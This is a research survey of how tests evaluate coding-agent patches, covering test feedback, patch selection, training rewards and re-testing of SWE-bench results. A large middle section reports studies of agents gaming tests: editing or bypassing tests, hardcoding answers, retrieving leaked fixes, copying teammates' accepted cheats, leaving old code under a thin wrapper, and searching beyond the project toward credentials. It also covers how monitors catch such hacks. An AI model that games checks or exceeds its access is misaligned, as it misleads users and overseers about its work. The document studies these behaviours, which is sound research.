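| Hidden fail-to-pass tests | 69.4% | 89.7% | 73.4% |

Qwen's tests made Qwen's repairs worse. The no-test figure describes the agent's first patches, so the drop suggests that bad feedback led Qwen to break correct patches more often than it fixed incorrect ones. Qwen wrote a test that failed on the old code and passed on the human fix for 22% of the tasks, compared with 88% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

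GPT-5.6 gained 4.2 points on Verified from tests written by the same model, but only 0.7 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Feedback from the hidden tests added 11.8 points on Pro. Tao and colleagues suggest that one narrow test covers less of a Pro task than of a Verified task, since the median Pro task has three fail-to-pass tests and the median Verified task has one. The hidden-test results need caution because the same tests guided the patches and then graded them. Even with hidden-test feedback, the Qwen agent failed 31% of the Verified tasks, so poor tests were not its only problem.

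Other experiments also found gains from better or more relevant tests:

- *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) reports that an agent using MiniMax-M3 resolved 68% of a sample of Pro tasks when it reasoned about inputs and expected outputs before writing tests, compared with 61% when it skipped that step.
- *SWE-Doctor* (2026) combines tests that reproduce the bug with a diagnosis of what the program does while they run. Removing either stage lowered the resolve rate on Pro by 8 to 10 points.
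- *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) describes giving agents a small, relevant selection of a project's existing tests. One agent solved 8.0% more issues and another 9.4% more, and both increases were statistically significant.

The null results and the gains are compatible because they involved different kinds of tests. Lin et al. and Chen et al. mostly varied whether agents used their own tests, which often repeated the agents' mistakes. The gains came when the tests contained information the agent had missed, either because people had written them for the project or because another process had worked out the expected behavior.

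### Choosing among candidate patches

To use tests as a filter, a scaffold first runs the agent several times on the same issue. The resulting patches differ because a model's output is partly random. A model then writes tests from the issue, and the scaffold runs them on every patch and submits the one that passes the most. Agentless selected its patches in a similar way. A filter can solve at most the tasks for which at least one patch is correct, and it solves fewer if it chooses the wrong patch for any of them.

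*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) compared several filters on the same patches. Two small Qwen models each produced 16 candidates for each of the 500 Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests, and GPT-5 judged patches for the methods that needed a model to read them.

| Basis for choosing one of 16 patches | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
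|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Similarity to the other candidates | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Claude's tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5's estimate of correctness | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Claude's checklist, graded by GPT-5 | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Hidden benchmark tests | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Choosing patches with Claude's tests worked much better than choosing at random, but it achieved only a little over a third of the possible gain. It was barely better than picking the patch whose text most resembled the others, which requires no understanding of the issue. The checklist worked best. Claude wrote it by exploring the repository and listing what a good patch should do, including which files it should leave alone. GPT-5 then graded each item without running any code.

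Using tests to choose among an agent's attempts can even give a worse result than a single attempt. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing from 32 candidates per Verified task. Agentless-style tests raised the resolve rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% for a single attempt to 52.6%, but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 65.0%. A newer test-based method reached 54.6% and 67.6%, respectively. The paper's own reward model, which estimates from an attempt's log whether it succeeded, reached 62.0% and 74.6%.

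*R2E-Gym* (2025) offers an explanation. Tests often give several candidate patches similar scores. A model can rank those patches more finely, but the agent's commentary can sway it even when the patch is wrong. Each method alone leveled off at a resolve rate of about 43% on Verified, and combining them reached 51%. In *SWE-World* (2026), a model predicted a test report for each patch instead of running the tests. Using these predictions to choose among eight candidates raised the resolve rate from 55.0% to 68.2%.

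### How well agents' tests judge patches

Feedback and selection depend on whether a test distinguishes correct patches from incorrect ones. Researchers usually check a generated test by running it on the old code, where it should fail, and on the human fix, where it should pass. Lu and colleagues added a demanding second check in their benchmark, SWEPatchTest, that uses many other patches for the same issue.

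The researchers started with 1,144 tasks from three benchmarks. A language model and human reviewers removed tasks with weak official tests or tests tied to one implementation. The researchers also removed issues that a panel of agents could consistently reproduce. This left 619 difficult tasks in ten programming languages, so the results probably understate how well agents test ordinary bugs.

For these tasks, Lu and colleagues collected 82,579 patches written by coding agents. They labeled each patch correct if it passed the official tests and incorrect if it failed, and removed near-duplicates. The average task has about 45 correct patches and 89 incorrect ones. The agent that writes the new tests is not shown any of these patches.

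The main score is the joint validation rate, or JVR. For each task, let *g* be 1 if the new test suite fails on the old code and passes on the human fix, and 0 otherwise. Let *w* be the share of incorrect patches that the suite rejects, and *c* the share of correct patches that it accepts. Over *N* tasks, the score is:

`JVR = (number of tasks with g = 1, w = 1 and c = 1) / N`

GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had the highest JVR of the 12 configurations, at 9.21%, although its suites passed the usual check for 59.29% of the tasks. Its suites rejected 88.57% of incorrect patches but accepted only 50.20% of correct ones. A high rejection rate alone means little, since a suite that failed on every patch would reject all the incorrect ones. Claude Opus 4.8's suites were more balanced, rejecting 74% of incorrect patches and accepting 76% of correct ones, but its JVR was only 5.49%.

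The JVR depends heavily on the number of patches. If a suite had a 99% chance of judging each patch correctly and its errors were independent, it would judge all 133 patches for an average task correctly only about a quarter of the time. *TestPrism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used ten implementations per task, including the human fix. Its best configuration judged all ten correctly on 28.00% of 300 tasks, and passed the check on the old code and the human fix on 59.67%, almost the same as in SWEPatchTest. For 50 of the tasks, Li and colleagues kept the test suites fixed and added implementations. Average success across six models fell from 49% with only the human fix to 23% with 15 implementations.

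They also examined 286 failures. Half involved faulty checks, such as a test for a bracket parser that counted the results without checking their contents. Another 35% came from missing cases. For example, the test suite for a poker program never compared a straight starting with an ace against three of a kind, so it accepted code that misread the straight as a weaker hand. The rest came from errors in running the tests.

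A test suite can pass the usual check and still accept wrong patches and reject correct ones, as happened in the Caddy task described earlier, about a web server's list of addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, so it accepted patch 65, which the official tests reject. The test also required an error when the list was empty, so it rejected patch 13, which the official tests accept.

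SWEPatchTest counts both verdicts as mistakes, although the issue doesn't settle either point. A maintainer might care about one, both or neither. The labels come from the official tests, so the JVR measures agreement with those tests. Any remaining flaws in them count against a generated suite that is correct. The same problem affects Lin and colleagues' finding that agents' own tests often passed before the hidden tests failed. The patch was probably wrong in most of these cases, but the test results alone don't show how often the hidden tests were at fault.

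### Tests as a reward in training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same issue several times, and software runs tests on each final patch. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that the actions in the better attempts become more likely. If all the attempts pass or all fail, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that task. If a weak test passes a wrong patch, training reinforces the actions that produced it, including any cheating.

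Shum and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-30B with different rewards and measured its single-attempt success rate on the Verified tasks. The model resolved 51.8% of tasks when the reward was based on tests alone, and 54.8% when they added a score between 0 and 1 from their reward model. Unlike a pass/fail test result, this score can give a near miss more credit than a hopeless attempt.

Tests were roughly as useful a training reward as a good reward model, and much safer than a bad one. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages, the resolve rate was 33.3% after training with tests alone, 33.0% with the good reward model alone, and 35.7% with both. It was only 21.0% with a second reward model, whose scores were a poor guide to the actual chance of success, even though that model had looked about as good as the first when the researchers used it to choose among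 candidates.

Tao and colleagues trained a repair agent with either generated tests or the training tasks' official tests, using the tests both as feedback and as part of the reward. The agent resolved 72.6% of the Verified tasks after training with official tests and 70.9% after training with generated tests. The gap is small enough that chance differences between training runs could matter.

Training the test writer had a larger effect. The Qwen model first learned from a stronger model's examples. It then earned a full reward only if its test failed on the old code, passed on the human fix and correctly sorted a set of labeled patches. After training, it wrote a test that met the first two conditions for 62% of Verified tasks, up from 22%. The original repair agent resolved 64.1% of the tasks with the trained writer's tests, 57.3% with the untrained writer's tests and 61.2% with no tests.

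Lu and colleagues studied a related method, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded examples. Their baseline was a Qwen3-30B model trained on 1.9 billion tokens of repair work. Two other versions added 2 billion tokens of test-writing examples, selected in one version by the usual check on the human fix and in the other by how well the tests separated correct patches from incorrect ones. A fourth version had 4 billion tokens of examples selected by the second method. The table gives average resolve rates over four attempts per task.

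| Training data | JVR | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair examples only | 1.29% | 67.53% | 55.08% | 46.56% |
| Plus tests selected on the human fix | 2.26% | 69.47% | 62.05% | 48.97% |
| Plus tests selected on many patches | 3.23% | 70.24% | 63.02% | 49.18% |
| Plus twice as many of the latter | 3.88% | 71.84% | 63.30% | 50.70% |

Training on better-validated tests improved repair on all three benchmarks, but most of the gain came from including any test-writing examples. With the same amount of data, selecting the better-validated ones added 0.77 points on Verified, 0.97 on Multilingual and 0.21 on Pro. Some of the improvement may have come simply from more training, since no version received an extra 2 billion tokens of repair examples for comparison. The researchers also selected examples by their agreement with official tests and graded the repairs with official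 tests, so the model may partly have learned what such tests usually check.

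## Experiments in which agents pass the tests without doing the task

In reward hacking, a model passes an automated check without doing the requested work. A coding agent can do this by editing a failing test, by writing code that recognizes the test's inputs and returns the expected answers, or by finding an existing solution and copying it.

An agent that misreads an issue and submits a wrong patch has made an honest error, even if the patch passes. A test result doesn't show whether an agent passed through such an error or by knowingly avoiding the task, so Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had language models read the logs of 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. The researchers counted a violation only if the log showed a concrete way around the task, evidence that the agent had chosen it knowingly, and a connection to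 the grade. In one run, an agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file when the task called for an existing one. The grader accepted this, and Luo and colleagues classed the pass as unearned but not as a violation.

Some studies define reward hacking more loosely. For *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programs to build, with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combined them. They treat the gap between the two pass rates as reward hacking. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs, which is clearly reward hacking. But the gap also includes agents that built each feature honestly and failed to make the features work together. At the 90th percentile of runs, the gap grows by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. This is good evidence that visible tests reveal less about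 larger programs, but it does not show how often agents cheat.

### Why training on test results encourages it

When passing tests earns the reward, training reinforces shortcuts along with real fixes. One common shortcut was to look up the later human fix, which some SWE-bench environments used to include in their copy of the project's history. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a Qwen model that tended to earn reward this way when it trained in environments that had not been cleaned of these fixes. At the AI company Poolside, a model in training gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro over one weekend. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, traced the gain to the same kind of leak.

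Models can pass tests without doing the task even when they answer, if asked, that this is not what the user wants. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast numerical routine and instead planned to return the answer the grader had already computed. METR asked the model ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

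Training on tests doesn't always teach a model to hack them. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, small Qwen models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for hacks. A model probably has to find a shortcut before training can reinforce it, and stronger models find more of them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that training a model to have a particular character did not prevent it from hacking when it was later trained on coding tasks that rewarded hacking.

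### Tests that no honest patch can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes the tests contradict the task, so researchers do not have to judge an agent's intent from logs. For example, if the task is to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, a test may require it to reject 7. An agent that follows the request fails, so any pass points to a shortcut.

Researchers made two altered versions of each of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The "one-off" version changes one expected result in the tests, and the "conflicting" version adds a check that contradicts an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that the human fix and an empty patch both failed the altered tests. Unlike in ordinary SWE-bench grading, the agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. The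 researchers instructed them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. The Claude models mostly passed by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that returned different values for the same input on successive calls.

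In a few of these passes, the agent may have misunderstood the task. One Django task was to stop a database backend from using outdated option names, but the altered test passed only if the outdated name took priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misread the task.

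### When a teammate's cheat is accepted

Agents increasingly work in groups and read each other's code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how this affects their behavior in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on the contest problems from ImpossibleBench. Every agent was told not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to abort and explain if it could not complete the task.

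Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which software had labeled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the effect came from one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents given no teammates' code, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when it was left out. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, but an accepted cheat also shows them a method that works. The experiments support both explanations. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced the share of agents that copied the cheat from 96% to 68%, still far above the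 rate for agents working alone.

Vaid also replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Rejected pull requests stay visible on GitHub too, so a similar effect is possible there, but the study did not test this. Warnings from honest teammates worked better when they came early. When the record had no labels, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. After a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

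The size of the effect depends on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found a different ordering of models, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying hacks far more often than GPT-5.5. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so these rates do not measure how often one would arise in practice.

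### Migrations that leave the old code in place

The cheats so far relied on faulty tests, but an agent can also pass correct tests by doing nothing. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) sets 20 migration tasks, in which an agent must move a whole project to another programming language, framework, platform or build system without changing its behavior. The old program already behaves correctly, so an agent that returns it unchanged passes every behavioral test, however many there are.

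Hong and colleagues therefore graded each submission in three stages:

- **Migration audit:** GPT-5.6 Sol reads the old and new source code and judges whether the new technology has really replaced the old. It judges each criterion three times, and the majority verdict counts.
- **Behavioral tests:** Software runs a fixed suite, which totals 130,118 checks across the 20 tasks. One failed check means a score of zero.
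- **Agentic verification:** Six coding agents get an hour each to find a difference in behavior. They must supply a test that passes on the original and fails on the migrated version.

Eight models, in 26 configurations, attempted every task once.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Not migrated, failed some fixed checks | 150 |
| Not migrated, passed all fixed checks | 30 |
| Migrated, failed some fixed checks | 252 |
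| Migrated, passed all fixed checks, but an agent found a difference | 60 |
| Passed all three stages | 28 |

The fixed checks alone would have accepted 118 runs, and a quarter of those had not completed the migration. In some submissions, a thin layer of new code called the old program, which still did the work. The 60 runs that failed agentic verification did migrate the project but broke something that the fixed suite did not cover. In one, a web request with an extra space went to the wrong part of the program.

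Five of the 30 unmigrated runs may reflect poor engineering rather than a deliberate shortcut. They translated a C library into Rust statement by statement and met seven of the eight criteria, but they kept the original's manual memory management and so did not gain the safety that was the reason for the move. The audit was also somewhat strict. Two software researchers independently judged 156 runs and agreed with the model on 140. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model had rejected a migration that the researcher considered genuine.

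### Longer projects

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for hacking in projects that they estimated would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, such as writing a C compiler in Rust. Thirteen combinations of agent and model each attempted 20 tasks five times, for 1,300 runs. A language model helped review each log and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step toward an exploit, such as probing the grader. In 10.2% (132 runs), it submitted a clear bypass. The rate of submitted bypasses was 26.0% for GPT-5.5, 22.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. None of the 132 earned credit, because the benchmark combined hidden tests with other defenses, including restricted network access on some tasks and scans for forbidden shortcuts. Desai and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, since the review misses hacks that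 leave no trace. A bypass that got past both the grader and the review would have earned credit without being counted.

### What reduces it, and at what cost

Zhong and colleagues varied the conditions in ImpossibleBench and checked how each change affected results on the original, solvable tasks. Every comparison except the one between prompts used the SWE-bench tasks.

| Change | Effect on cheating | Cost or limit |
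|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Falls to nearly zero | Agents solve fewer of the original tasks |
| Make the tests read-only | Stops agents from editing tests | Other shortcuts remain |
| Stricter prompt, contest problems | GPT-5 falls from 92% to 1% | No significant loss on the original problems |
| Let the agent stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 falls from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% | Small loss, and much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
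| Allow one submission instead of several | Average falls from 38% to 33% | Average score on the original tasks falls from 83% to 80% |

Clearer instructions are easy to add, but their effect varies. The strictest prompt told agents to stop if they found a flawed test and not to shape their code to pass it. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time with a prompt like this, compared with 66% with a looser one. METR found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one AI research task. The option to call for a person reduced GPT-5's cheating more than the stricter prompt did, perhaps because it gave the agent an acceptable way to finish.

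Reading the transcripts catches many hacks, but not reliably on large codebases. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a model that judged solutions to contest problems was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection little. Zhong and colleagues' monitors, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, caught 86–89% of hacks on contest problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Newer models may do better. METR warns against using a monitor's verdicts to penalize a model in training, because the model may learn to hide its hacks instead of stopping.

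Developers can also remove the shortcut. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes deleting leaked fixes and spare copies of the target code, and restoring protected test files so that the agent's edits to them could not affect the score. Such repairs are easy to get wrong. Luo and colleagues blocked one route to a protected answer in a SWE-bench Pro task, but a hidden test remained readable elsewhere, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts.

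### How far the rates apply to ordinary issues

ImpossibleBench measures how often an agent cheats when no honest solution can pass the tests. Estimating the rate of cheating in ordinary work also requires knowing how often that situation arises. If 2% of tasks came with a visible test that contradicted the request, and an agent cheated on half of them, it would cheat on 1% of all tasks. Editing a test is not always cheating, since a change in what the program should do can make an old test wrong.

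The same model can cheat much more often on one set of tasks than on another. METR found that o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software and research tasks, but more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where the model could see the whole scoring program. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that agents searched for a ready-made answer most often on the hardest problems and rarely on easy ones. In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks that were originally easier. They suggest that even a shortcut takes some understanding of the code.

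Audits of benchmarks built from real issues are closer to ordinary work. Luo and colleagues compared models on SWE-bench Pro tasks that the models had passed, and counted a task if any passing attempt contained a violation. The share of tasks with violations rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Access to the internet and to project history differed between runs, so better behavior may not explain the whole drop. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Luo and colleagues reported rates between 0% and 13%.

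Most of the violations on SWE-bench Pro involved finding the known fix. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain), an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions. When Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the 63% held across the benchmark, retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but blocking them lowered the score by only 14. The model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix.

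A newly reported bug usually has no existing fix for an agent to find. If a later version of the project does contain one, a developer may be glad for the agent to use it. These high rates therefore better indicate how much a benchmark score is inflated than how often an agent would submit a fake fix at work. Searching for a fix can still cause trouble. Gui's agents kept looking in an environment with no answer to find, and some moved on from the project's files to the rest of the machine. Gui points out that on a developer's own computer, the same commands would reach other repositories and stored credentials.

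## Re-testing patches that had already passed

An agent can also work honestly and still submit a wrong patch that passes the tests. To measure how often this happens, researchers check patches that passed SWE-bench's tests more strictly and count how many fail. They don't need to rerun the agents, because many teams publish their patches when they submit results to the leaderboard.

If the patches stay the same, adding tests that must all pass can never increase the number accepted, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. A lower score is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the studies' conclusions depend on whether the newly rejected patches are really wrong. The studies also don't cover correct patches that the original tests rejected, although in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) many failed patches passed once the researchers loosened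 overly specific tests.

### Existing tests that the grading missed

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's full set of test files on 877 passing patches from three agents (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands), which had resolved between 53% and 62% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They ran the tests once with the agent's patch and once with the human fix, and counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the human fix passed. They repeated those tests 20 times with the human fix to exclude flaky ones, whose results vary from run to run. They also ignored failures over coding conventions alone, such as trailing spaces.

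Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed. The agents' resolve rates fell by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points, or 4.5 on average. In one Django task, the agent had to make the framework encode session data in an older format when a setting specified it. Its patch passed the graded tests but failed a test in another file, apparently because Django's decoder for the older format could not read the result.

These 68 verdicts are hard to dispute, since the projects' own developers wrote the tests. But they show a gap in the benchmark's grading more than a limit of automated testing. The extra test files were already in the repository, so the agents could have run them, and a project with continuous integration would normally run them on every pull request. Continuous integration might also have caught the convention errors that Wang and colleagues set aside.

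The grading software lost other existing tests when it read the results. SWE-bench extracts results from the printed log with a parser, about 23 lines of text-matching code per project. For some tests, Django prints the name on one line and a description with the result on the next. The parser took the description as the name, so one task's list of pass-to-pass tests included an entry called "Regression for #9362". If the parser misses a test altogether, the test never enters the list, and a patch can break it and still pass.

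*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) identified these errors and introduced a better parser, which changed the test lists for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. Across 45 agents on the December 2024 leaderboard, the new parser showed that 79 patches marked as passing on Verified had failed. New tests, described below, exposed 92 wrong patches. Two patches are in both groups, so there were 169 wrong patches in total, and the new parser caught almost half of them.

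### Reading patches and comparing their behavior

A wrong patch may not break any existing test, so someone has to judge the patch itself. For *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 passing patches that SWE-agent with GPT-4 had produced on the full SWE-bench. Three of them independently compared each patch with the issue and the human fix, then settled disagreements by discussion.

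They blamed weak tests for 78 of the passes (31%). Of these patches, 32 were incorrect, 37 incomplete, and 9 changed different files or functions from the human fix. For another 82 patches, the issue or its comments already contained the solution. Such patches can still be correct, so the combined 64% they called "suspicious" is not an error rate. On the Verified subset, they judged 25 of 112 passing patches (22%) incorrect or incomplete.

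People who judge patches by reading them also make mistakes. One of the patches that Aleithan and colleagues call incorrect lets Django iterate over an ordered set in reverse. The human fix reverses the dictionary that stores the set, and they fault the agent for reversing only the dictionary's keys. But reversing a dictionary in Python yields its keys in reverse order, so on that description the two patches should produce the same elements. Experienced developers also disagree with each other about whether patches are correct. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professionals judged 189 patches from older repair tools. Each patch received five judgments, and all five agreed for only 62% of the patches.

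Before judging the patches, Wang and colleagues used their tool, PatchDiff, to look for differences in behavior between each agent's patch and the human fix. PatchDiff prompts GPT-4o mini to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other, and it keeps only tests whose results hold up over repeated runs. It found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). The full developer test suites had missed 215 of these.

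One difference exposed a clear mistake in the agent's patch. SymPy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off. The human fix corrected the check, while the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. PatchDiff's test created a point with an imaginary coordinate. The human fix correctly rejected it, but the agent's patch accepted it.

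Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issue did not specify the behavior in question. In one such case, a user could not save a Matplotlib figure to a file. The human fix and the agent's patch both solved this, but when the figure was reloaded, the human fix kept its drawing surface available and the agent's patch left it empty.

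If the 22 wrong patches are representative of the 260, adding the errors that only the full suites caught gives an estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. If the 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the estimate would be about 31%.

### New tests written by models

UTBoost uses GPT-4o to find where to add tests in a project's code and then to write them from the issue and the original tests. When an agent's patch and the human fix gave different results, two of the researchers reviewed the case by hand. Yu and colleagues found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks (15.7%) were wrong. This rate covers only the tasks with insufficient tests, so it does not apply to the whole benchmark.

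For example, one task was to make the plotting library seaborn fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test removed values from both columns, and the new one removed a value only from the first. One agent's patch dropped missing values from each column separately, so in the new test the columns had different lengths and the patch reported an error.

In SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues (Boxi Yu led both projects) used a more aggressive method on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents at the end of 2025. GPT-5 saw the human fix as well as the issue and wrote tests in several steps:

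1. It wrote an initial set of tests, then revised any that seemed tied to details of the human fix.
2. Software identified lines of code related to the fix that no test had run, and GPT-5 added tests for them.
3. GPT-5 wrote deliberately wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, and then wrote tests to reject them. It also loosened tests that rejected harmless variations.

One task required the astronomy library Astropy to read a data format regardless of case. GPT-5's wrong fix accepted the special value `NO` as "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passed because the original tests didn't include mixed case, so GPT-5 added a test that did.

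The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.78%) and lowered the average resolve rate by 14.56 points. Half of the tasks had at least one newly rejected patch. Most of the fall, 10.34 points, came from the initial set of tests, which were produced by simply asking a strong model for more tests. On 150 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, the average fall was 16.46 points, so tasks that are hard to solve can evidently have weak tests too.

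Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, also altered human fixes to look for gaps in the tests. In 77% of the Verified tasks, at least one altered fix passed all the original tests. This figure does not measure how often agents submit such fixes. When they re-tested the ten best agents with 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks, resolve rates fell by 4.2% to 9.0%.

One example is an error that a maintainer would probably care about. An issue asked Django to change the output of `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to put on a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, has to undo that escaping before it turns addresses into links. The human fix updated both functions, but the agent Trae updated only `escape()`. Its patch passed because the original test never called `urlize()`.

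### The password case

The Django password task described earlier shows how much can depend on one new test. The human fix contains this line:

`subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)`

A typical agent's patch leaves out the conversion to a string:

`env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd`

Both lines store the same value when the password is `secret`, the only one in the original test. The new test uses a number, such as 123456. The human fix converts the number to text, but the agent's patch passes it on unchanged, and Python fails to start the client. All 25 patches without the conversion failed the new test, including one from TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, the top-ranked agent at the time.

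Django's settings are Python code, so a user could write a numeric password without quotation marks. But Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue does not mention such passwords, and a maintainer might simply tell the user to add the quotation marks.

Either way, a decision about one test determined 25 verdicts. The 2,184 rejections in SWE-ABS came from 251 tasks, or about nine per task. They are far from independent, so a few overly strict tests could change the total noticeably.

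### Why the estimates differ

The table compares results on SWE-bench Verified.

| Check | Passing patches | Share judged wrong | Average fall in resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (Aleithan and colleagues) | 112 from one agent | 22.3% | 5.0 points |
| Full developer suites (Wang and colleagues) | 877 from three agents | 7.8% | 4.5 points |
| Suites plus PatchDiff and inspection (Wang and colleagues) | The same 877 | About 11% (estimate) | 6.4 points |
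| UTBoost's tests, rerun for SWE-ABS (Yu and colleagues) | 11,041 from 30 agents | 1.0% | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS's tests (Yu and colleagues) | The same 11,041 | 19.8% | 14.6 points |

The last two rows are the most informative because they cover the same patches. Changing only the tests raised the share judged wrong from 1% to 20%. UTBoost used an older model that did not see the human fix when it wrote its tests. Seeing the fix helps a model find cases that an agent missed, but it also makes it easier to copy details that the issue never required.

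The choice of agents seems to matter less. Yu and colleagues also applied SWE-ABS to 29 models that used the same minimal scaffold. The new tests rejected 21–25% of the passing patches from the five best models and 25–30% of those from the five weakest. Among the top 30 agents, the share ranged from 14% to 26%. The newest agents in the study date from December 2025, when the best score was 78.8%, so the share could differ for models that now pass up to 97% of the tasks.

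The studies also define a wrong patch differently. With the full developer test suites, a patch is wrong if it fails a test that the human fix passes. Inspectors judged whether a patch met the issue's requirements without causing new errors, and they could leave a case undecided. SWE-ABS counts a patch as wrong if it fails any of the benchmark's new tests. Wu and colleagues therefore advise against pooling the studies' rates of wrong patches.

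These shares measure how many of the passing patches are wrong, whereas the false-accept chance *f* from the theory section is the share of wrong patches that pass. The SWE-ABS results allow a rough estimate of *f*. Its 30 agents attempted 500 tasks each, and 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts did not pass the original tests. If all of those attempts and the 2,184 patches rejected on re-testing were wrong, the original tests let through 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches, so *f* was about 36%. The 11% estimate by Wang and colleagues gives an *f* of about 13%.

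### Whether the new tests ask for too much

Yu and colleagues inspected SWE-ABS's new tests for all 500 tasks and found that the initial tests for 53 were tied to details of the human fix and could reject correct patches. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying a certain kind of data. The human fix displayed the data safely and happened to cut the output to 42 characters. The new test required that limit, so it would have rejected a correct patch with longer output.

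SWE-ABS reports its main results after correcting the 53 faulty sets of tests. It describes 10.6% as its false-negative rate, but as Wu and colleagues note, that figure is the share of tasks with faulty tests (53 of 500), not the share of correct patches rejected, which nobody has measured for SWE-ABS. The researchers sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, and logic errors (47) and incomplete fixes (35) were the most common. They reported no category for patches that were correct after all.

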